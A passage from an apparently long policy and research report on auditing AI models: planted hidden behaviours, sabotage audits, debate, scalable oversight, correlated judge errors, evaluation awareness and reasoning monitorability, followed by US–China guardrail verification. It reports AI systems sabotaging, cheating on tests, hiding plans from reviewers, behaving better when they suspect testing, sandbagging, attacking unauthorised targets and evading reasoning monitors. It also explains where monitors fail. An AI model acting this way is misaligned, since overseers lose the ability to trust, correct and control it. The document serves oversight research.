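Researchers test auditors by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the auditors find it. In an early test, Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. The model had learned about 52 odd habits that such systems supposedly reward. Three of four human teams discovered the hidden aim. An AI investigator that Anthropic tested in July 2025 found it in only 10 to 13% of attempts, or 42% when it could pool the findings of several investigations, according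 to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*.

Anthropic built two other agents at the same time, and these did better on easier tasks. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. The other wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to.

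Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran a much larger trial in *AuditBench* (2026). They gave copies of an open model 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour through either sample conversations or documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess using one of two methods, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

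The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, which sometimes revealed what the target had learned in training. Success depended heavily on how the target had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned the behaviour from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a frontier model with a real fault.

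These success rates are generous because the investigator could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. In a real audit, somebody would have to check all ten. However, the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven reliably showed their behaviour on prompts meant to trigger it. A new method, which retrains a limited number of parameters, worked on all seven. The screened models were versions of Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than the model behind AuditBench's main results, so the screening casts only limited doubt on those results.

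The investigator sometimes missed the fault even when it had the right evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Better tools are therefore not enough if the auditor can't interpret their results.

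A human reviewer can catch some of what an AI auditor misses. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri, an automated auditing tool, produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 instructions. A researcher who didn't know which versions were which had two hours to review the results and classified all five correctly. Petri's own grades and summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

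Petri had found the evidence against the other two, but averaging the grades hid it. In one conversation, a saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The grades for single conversations nearly always reflected such behaviour. But if 20 of 2,100 conversations get a grade of 10 for sabotage and the rest get 2, the average is still below 2.1, and a harmless model that often behaves oddly can easily score as high. The researcher succeeded by reading the conversations with the highest grades.

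The test was easier than it might have been because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. It was also unusually hard in another respect, because the two harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues think Petri alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if it had compared them with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Repairing the faults that auditors find

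Once researchers can measure a fault, AI systems can also do much of the work of reducing it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults in small open models, including deception and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each fault, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. If an AI reviewer approved the code, the target model was trained for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate system scored the result on three to five tests without revealing the test questions, and the AI researcher then tried again.

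Chen and colleagues scored each method on each test by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

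For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the AI researchers had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and did better than no treatment in nearly all of the Petri audits.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This is weak evidence about who is the better researcher, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas, while each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is more informative about cost, since five AI researchers working for 48 hours cost at most about $960 in model fees, not counting the chips they trained on, and one human cost up to $1,200 for eight hours.

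Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's safety score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Petri both guided the training and measured the result, so part of the gain may be specific to Petri's tests.

The study also tested AI monitoring by having a monitor check the 1,601 methods for cheating. It caught 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an AI researcher had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten imitated the format of the tests in their training data, and eight tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault. But the model that confirmed the cheating was the same one that did the research, so the true rate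 could be higher.

This arrangement is limited because people still have to choose the tests. If nobody has noticed a fault, there is no test for it and the AI researchers have nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues add that some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so each attempt would take much longer than 30 minutes. Safety work could then fall behind the development of new capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

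### Debate

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system judges which is right. The method is meant for questions whose answers the judge can't easily check. Proponents hope the honest side will usually win because its opponent's mistakes are easier to recognise once somebody points them out.

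Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, far too many for the judge to check. But if a false claim there makes the conclusion false, the critic can point to the faulty claim at each level, and the judge needs to follow only six choices and check one claim at the end. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the mathematical version of this result, in which a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE is a class that contains many problems thought to be far too hard for such a judge alone. In practice, models don't play perfectly, and many arguments don't divide so neatly.

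Debate experiments from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Irving and colleagues showed that debaters could help a judge with limited information classify images. In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not make human judges more accurate. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed when the judge had all the information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal infer in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that some of the earlier gains came from giving the judge evidence, not from helping the judge reason about it.

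In one experiment, a strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic could agree or disagree with its answer, and a weaker judge that saw the whole problem decided whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, this debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with hearing only the solver, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

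Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Further rounds after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test for both conditions on its own models before relying on debate.

Debate may be more useful in training, where the judge's verdict becomes the reward. A model can then learn to please the judge instead of being right, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If it accepted the answer six times, the solver received 0.75 points and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key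 only to measure accuracy, not to set these rewards.

Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With one, accuracy reached 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high. Training with the answer key gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key developers wouldn't know when to stop training. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials its critiques kept getting longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words or fewer solved this, but it also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated mistakes.

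*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing answers in three short turns each. The share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which left more than four in ten still wrong. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong. Combining several people's votes, with some counting for more than others, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

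AI judges benefited much less. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges didn't help significantly either. When a panel used only one model, outnumbered members gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The opposite happened in panels that mixed different models.

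These results are less encouraging than those of Elasky and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks differ. A judge can check an objection to a calculation or a program by working through it, but it can't check a disputed fact about an unfamiliar technology that way. There is also no known correct answer to whether a new model is safe to release, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that an AI judge could settle that question.

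## When an AI auditor can be trusted

Suppose a developer releases a model because an AI auditor found nothing wrong with it. That result is good evidence of safety only under four conditions:

1. The auditor is capable enough to recognise the faults it is looking for.
2. Its errors differ from those of the model it audits, and from those of any other auditor that checks the same model.
3. The model behaves in the test as it will in use.
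4. Somebody can check the auditor.

The most important condition depends on the fault. If a model is mistaken about which chemicals are dangerous to mix, it has no reason to act differently in a test, but an auditor trained on similar data may make the same mistake. If a model has learned to pursue an aim of its own and conceal it, the main worry is that it will behave well only during tests.

### Auditing a stronger model

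*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. It used four games, each between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the one secret enemy among them. In Debate, the overseer judges between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, it inspects programs in which the other model may have hidden a fault. In Wargames, it tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company while a third model narrates events.

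The players received Elo ratings, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points higher wins ten games for every loss. Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating for overseeing and another for evading oversight, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They projected how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

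| Game | Projected success | As general ability rises |
|---|---:|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improve, overseers faster |
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters stay the same |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improve, attackers faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseers improve, escaping AIs stay about the same |

Debate looks much the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

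The projections already allow for intermediate overseers where these help. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, and every check must succeed. Suppose a game favours the overseer by 400 points when both players have the same general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for either player. An overseer facing a model 400 points stronger wins half the time. With one evenly spaced model in between, each check succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three in between, each check succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

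The rate for Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic. In the games, even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest overseers. More capable attackers did better because more of their backdoors worked, and they were no better at disguising the working ones. The projection assumes that this advantage keeps growing, but it should level off once nearly all their backdoors work.

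The games were also simpler than real audits. The models misbehaved because they were instructed to, and nobody had trained them to deceive. Each backdoor was in one short program, whereas a real attack can span many files. But the overseers could see only text, while a real auditor may also be able to examine a model's internal activity.

Two papers from 2026 build on this research. *Thinking Out Loud* studies deception in negotiations between stronger and weaker models, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes a method with formal guarantees for supervising agents while they work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's new flagship model in September, provides more direct evidence about current models. OpenAI told Astra to do an ordinary programming task while secretly sabotaging a copy of the company's systems, for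 example by disabling monitoring.

Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at getting past monitors that saw only its written reasoning. But it almost never got past a monitor that saw everything it did and raised an alarm at slight suspicion. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice alerts the security team immediately only in the most urgent cases, and it sometimes gave the sabotage a lower priority. Whether an auditor is capable enough therefore depends partly on how many false alarms its users will tolerate.

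Even a small failure rate adds up over repeated audits. Suppose developers produce a new generation of models every three months, and each time there is a 10% chance that the auditor passes a model that then escapes control. The chance that this never happens over seven generations (21 months) is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

### Shared errors

A second auditor is useful only if it catches cases that the first one misses. Suppose two auditors each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always fail on the same cases, both miss 10%. In general, if each misses a share m and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

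m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two auditors each miss 10% of problems and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of problems. The second auditor then catches less than half of what the first one misses, instead of the nine-tenths it would catch if their misses were independent.

Current models may be about this similar. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). On 300 cases about safety, the correlation was 0.60. Finding dangerous faults is a different task, but if the correlation were 0.56 there too, the two auditors in the example would both miss 6.0% of them.

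Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping. When someone uses n judges to estimate an error rate, they provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.56, three judges are worth 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth fewer than 1.8.

Using models from different companies did little to reduce the overlap in errors. Among six frontier models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. The small models were right only 66% of the time, but a weak auditor that makes different mistakes can still be more useful than a strong one that makes the same mistakes. If one auditor misses 10% of harmful cases, another misses 34% and the correlation is 0.07, both miss about 4.4%,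 compared with 6.0% for two strong auditors. But a weak auditor may also wrongly flag a third of harmless cases, so it would be practical only where there are few cases to check.

The same arithmetic applies to an auditor and the model it audits. If a model gets 10% of questions wrong and the auditor would accept a wrong answer to 10% of them, the auditor misses errors in 1% of the answers if their errors are independent and in 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI judges, which graded models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers tended to match their own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama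 model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model 41%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study used older models and multiple-choice questions, and could not show that similarity causes the favouritism, but later studies also found shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports them even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, though these models were also older and may have seen some of the answers in training.

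An average correlation can also hide the worst cases. Hossain and colleagues found that when a fault affects only one group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority's verdicts become less reliable. A model that tried to deceive its auditors would benefit most when they all fail together, even if that rarely happens in ordinary tests.

### Behaviour under test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to examine Astra before its release. According to the system card, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that, given Astra's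 high evaluation awareness and the short testing time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Rodriguez goes further and says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, but Apollo was judging only the evidence from its own tests.

A model's awareness that it is being tested makes the test misleading only if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the outside tester peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it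 tentative. If it is typical, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises as one could make cheating look about five times rarer than it is.

Anthropic's own measurements also suggest that models are becoming more aware of being tested. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, so it did not have to rely on what the model wrote. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, these tools linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards (thezvi, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether awareness made the model's choices better or worse.

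Recognising a test can make models behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although their reasoning mentioned a test in 57 to 84% of test runs and only 5 to 24% of real cases. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed what the test measured, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about ignoring malicious instructions. The study matched tests to real cases only approximately. Still, if awareness can change the results in either direction, nobody can correct for it by adding a few points to every model's measured rate of misbehaviour.

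One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 programming tasks its staff had given to AI agents and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them in a simulation. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of cases, far less often than in Apollo's tests. Astra still did better when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had mentioned a test. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in that kind of work, though either model may have recognised the simulation without mentioning it.

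A good result in one test may not carry over to another. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, whereas Sol did so 48% of the time. But in simulated hacking exercises by UK AISI, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade it. Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that the exercise might be a simulation, so UK AISI could not tell whether Astra would do the same in reality.

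Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports tests by the startup Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Awareness alone is unlikely to explain the wide gap between Astra and Gemini, but it could explain the smaller one between Astra and Opus.

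Chinese models are developing the same ability. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that their evaluation awareness rose from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months. The finding comes from Neo Research, a lab that tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

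### Reading a model's reasoning

If a model wrote down its real reasons for everything it did, an auditor could tell good behaviour from good behaviour for show. The Astra system card suggests that telling them apart is becoming harder. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, and counted how often they complied. When the reasoning was of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra described a sunlit desk in its reasoning and still answered correctly. A model that can do this on request might also be able to write reasoning that misleads an auditor.

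Astra also writes down less of its reasoning. In one test, just learning that a monitor would read its reasoning led it to write less. It can do much more than earlier models without any written reasoning, and UK AISI's results suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. When OpenAI told it to do badly on tests, it could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch this.

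OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a difficult task inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. A critique on the forum LessWrong, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, calls OpenAI's confidence unjustified. Even if OpenAI is right, this limit will offer less protection as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

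Monitors can still watch what a model does. OpenAI's monitors were better at judging Astra than Sol when they saw only actions, partly because Astra was clumsier at hiding leaked information. Monitors can catch a deleted database or a disabled alarm from actions alone, but they often can't tell whether a model failed a test deliberately or was unable to pass it. That is a serious gap in release testing, because a model that hid a dangerous skill by failing on purpose would be judged safe. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring deteriorate beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

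### Who audits the auditor

If a second AI system checks the auditor, something must check the second system too. This regress ends only where people can establish the facts without relying on an AI system's judgement. In OpenAI's sabotage test, ordinary software could check whether Astra had disabled the monitoring, so the company knew for certain when its AI monitors were wrong. Nobody can check in this way whether a new model would be safe in every situation it might encounter. The usual replies to the regress each solve only part of the problem.

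An older, simpler model may be easier to trust because it is less skilled at deceiving people. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-5.4 Thinking read Astra's reasoning for signs that Astra was adapting its behaviour to the test. But a simpler auditor is more likely to miss what a stronger model is doing. The simpler auditor is most useful when it can see all of the stronger model's actions and people are able to investigate many false alarms.

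Researchers can measure an auditor's performance directly by planting faults, but they need many faults to get reliable figures. An auditor that misses 10% of faults still has about a 4% chance of finding all 30 planted in a test. To show with 95% confidence that an auditor misses fewer than 1%, researchers would need to plant about 300 faults and have it find every one. Even then, the result applies only to similar faults. In AuditBench, for example, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the models had learned the fault. Planted cases may also be the only evidence that an auditor can detect the worst behaviour. OpenAI's monitor, for instance, has given its highest severity rating only to planted cases and false alarms.

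Using auditors from other suppliers does little to reduce shared errors, as the correlations show, but these auditors have less reason to be lenient. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in most respects. A company that tested only its own models would have had less reason to publish such a comparison.

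People can check a sample of the auditor's decisions. If it grades 5% of conversations wrongly, a person who reads 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Rare misses are far harder to find. The monitor in the earlier example caught 95 of the 100 harmful sessions in a million, so the five it missed were among about 990,000 unflagged sessions. People would have to read about 450,000 of those to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the five.

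*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats human attention as a scarce resource and recommends clear rules on when an agent must stop and ask. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people approve a short list of decisions and requirements that software must satisfy, and that machines check each change against the list. People can read such a list carefully, but they must still trust the machines to apply it, and a harmful change might not violate anything on it.

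Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated more with harmful requests, but deception and power-seeking changed little, and it still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models. This is more reassuring than a good score on an ordinary test, though it is hard to know whether the researchers suppressed every relevant signal. The method also still relies on a model that must itself be trusted. In the Mythos 5.2 audit, an investigator used the internal readings to examine each conversation, and a judge model then scored the results.

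Careful use under supervision can reveal faults that all these methods miss. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen and strengthened the model's safeguards. Supervised use works only for faults that are not catastrophic the first time they appear.

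### Developers that grade their own models

When a developer uses its own model to audit its products, the auditor may favour a model that resembles it, and the developer profits if the product passes. Using another company's model may reduce that favouritism, but the developer still profits from a pass.

AI developers commonly use their own models to help evaluate their models. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far based on its own automated audit. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* points out that Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.6 to help debug that model's own evaluation, though it praises the company for disclosing this. OpenAI likewise used its own earlier models to monitor and judge Astra. Developers have good practical reasons for this, since they can let their own auditor see confidential code and unreleased models that they may not want to show a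 competitor.

The company also decides what the results mean. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, days after METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. thezvi considers the decision unjustified. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, though thezvi thinks the two are close in ability. Even an auditor that measured the model's skills perfectly would not have settled this dispute, which was over what the evidence implied.

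Outside testers reduce the conflict of interest only if they have enough time and access and don't depend on the developer for money. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls its conclusions. It has also developed safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates, but it ranked an Nvidia model among the worst for cheating. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see its written reasoning for only two of them. It compared Astra's awareness with GPT-5.5's because it couldn't see the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

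## Whether guardrails can bind a rival state

Apollo could test Astra because OpenAI gave it access. The American government can't order a Chinese company to give similar access, and it can't see how the Chinese army uses AI models. Anyone who says that Beijing would cheat on a halt therefore has to explain why Beijing would comply with guardrails.

Some guardrails benefit the country that adopts them whatever its rivals do. Others achieve little unless rivals adopt them too, and these raise the same doubts as a halt.

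### Guardrails worth adopting alone

Suppose that testing new models costs a country $3 billion and prevents accidents that would cost it $5 billion and its rival $4 billion. The country gains $2 billion by testing even if its rival tests nothing, so it has reason to test without a promise from the rival or inspections to verify one. Protecting power grids and hospitals against cyberattacks is similar, since the defending country gets most of the benefit.

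China already reviews AI before release for its own reasons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that generative AI services need clearance from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which requires large language model developers to submit security assessments. The American process, created by an executive order in June 2026, only encourages developers to give agencies up to 30 days' access before release. China's rule is stricter on paper, but the regulator's head is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, and its reviews probably do more to protect the Party from unwelcome answers than to protect people from biological weapons. A separate official Chinese framework, revised in September 2025, does cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

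Self-interest produces some safety, but less than the two countries would choose together. Suppose a stricter test costs each country another 3 and prevents a further 2 in damage at home and 4 abroad. Neither country would adopt it alone, even though each would gain 3 if both did.

It also removes the usual penalty for cheating. If China stopped testing, the United States could threaten to stop as well, but it would lose 2 by stopping, so China would have little reason to believe the threat. The United States would need some other penalty, such as barring untested Chinese models from the American market.

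### Guardrails that need both sides

A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models works only if both countries keep it, because criminals can use a model from either one. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that, for some risks, a country that complies alone puts itself at a disadvantage while hardly reducing the danger.

Suppose that keeping such models away from criminals is worth 5 to each country, but only if neither publishes one. A country that withholds its model loses sales and influence worth 2, and a country that publishes while its rival withholds gains customers worth 1.

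| | Rival withholds | Rival publishes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Country withholds | 3 | −2 |
| Country publishes | 1 | 0 |

This is a stag hunt. A country can't publish a dangerous model and still be protected from it, so each prefers to withhold if the other does. On these figures, a country should withhold if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If being the only one to publish won a country customers worth more than 3, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

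A halt is probably more tempting to break than a ban on publishing models. A secret training run could give the cheating country a decisive lead, whereas publishing a model also gives it to the country's rival. But China would give up more under a ban, because its companies publish most of their best models, and it would probably want something in return.

A government has some reason to keep people in charge of nuclear launch decisions even if its rival does not, because doing so makes it less likely to start a war by mistake. But if it fears that a very fast attack could destroy its command before anyone can respond, it will be tempted to automate its response. It can resist more easily if it believes its rival has also kept people in charge.

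### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors verify a halt by counting chips, visiting sites and measuring power, but to verify a guardrail they must find out what a model can do and how people use it.

| | Halt on large training runs | Duty to test before release |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | Chips, sites and computing time | A model's abilities, safeguards and use |
| How fast a cheat can change it | Months, to build a data centre | Minutes to days, to retrain or reconfigure a model |
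| Secrets at risk | Mainly the location and use of chips | Also model parameters and test questions |
| Likely harm from one missed breach | Possibly a decisive lead for the cheat | An untested model in use, which may or may not be dangerous |
| What each side gives up | Faster progress | Some time and secrecy |

Governments can accept a guardrail more easily than a halt because it lets them keep developing AI and lets the leading state keep most of its lead. But a guardrail is much harder to verify, because a model's behaviour can change quickly. A data centre takes months to build, while the AI researchers in the experiment by Chen and colleagues changed the behaviour of small models in about half an hour. A developer can also change what a model does without altering its parameters, by giving it new instructions or tools.

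Rules for military AI are the hardest to check. A single setting could determine whether the same drone software waits for a person to approve each target or attacks without approval. Even an inspector who saw the setting would not know how carefully officers reviewed each target, and an officer who has to approve 200 an hour has only 18 seconds for each.

Other breaches, such as a company publishing open weights, are public. Anyone can then test the model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then nobody can withdraw it. A secret training run is much harder to notice, but a government that notices one may have months to respond.

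### A shared duty to test before release

Suppose the United States and China agree that no company may release a frontier model, or use it widely inside the company, until testers have measured how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. If the risk is too high, the developer must reduce it and have the model tested again. Baker and colleagues use a similar rule as an example of what inspectors could verify. An inspector would need to see:

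1. a complete list of the developer's large models, including those it uses only internally;
2. the exact model that will go into use, with its safeguards, standing instructions and tools;
3. the results of tests whose questions the developer had not seen, including attempts to bring out abilities that the model might hide;
4. evidence that the developer is running the tested model and has submitted later changes for testing;
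5. evidence that no data centre, declared or hidden, is running a large model that nobody has tested;
6. the decision on each result, and what the developer did after a failure.

The first and fifth items require much of the same work as a halt, because inspectors who don't know where the chips are can't rule out an untested model. Baker and colleagues describe the shared task as identifying which models, data and code a developer has used, after which inspectors can run whatever tests the rule requires. Their methods cover the use of thousands of chips over several months, but would not cover a small military unit running a finished model on a few dozen chips.

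The second and fourth items are partly solvable. Inspectors can hash the parameters during the test and compare the result with a hash of the model in use. For a public service, they can also buy access under another name, send questions and compare the replies with those of the tested copy. About 60 questions would usually expose a substitute that answers 5% of questions differently. But inspectors would have to allow for small differences, because even identical models sometimes reply differently on different hardware, a practical problem that Baker and colleagues list. They also couldn't buy access to a model that a company or an army keeps to itself.

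Frequent updates also make testing difficult. If testers took the full 30 days that the American order allows, a company that changed its model every month would always have a version in testing. Inspectors would probably reserve full tests for large changes, but even a small change can remove a safeguard.

The third item runs into secrecy on both sides. According to the Asia Society, the American test of hacking ability is classified because publishing its thresholds could reveal what American hackers and defenders can do. Since 2024, the government's nuclear weapons laboratories have also tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. Washington would not share these test questions with a Chinese company, nor would the company give Washington its model. Chinese researchers have argued that serious safety assessment requires access to the systems being assessed, but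 officials in Washington can easily see this as an attempt to obtain American technology.

Even a perfect inspection would show only that a model had passed the agreed test. As Baker and colleagues point out, someone must still establish that a passing score means the risk is acceptable.

### AI as an inspector between states

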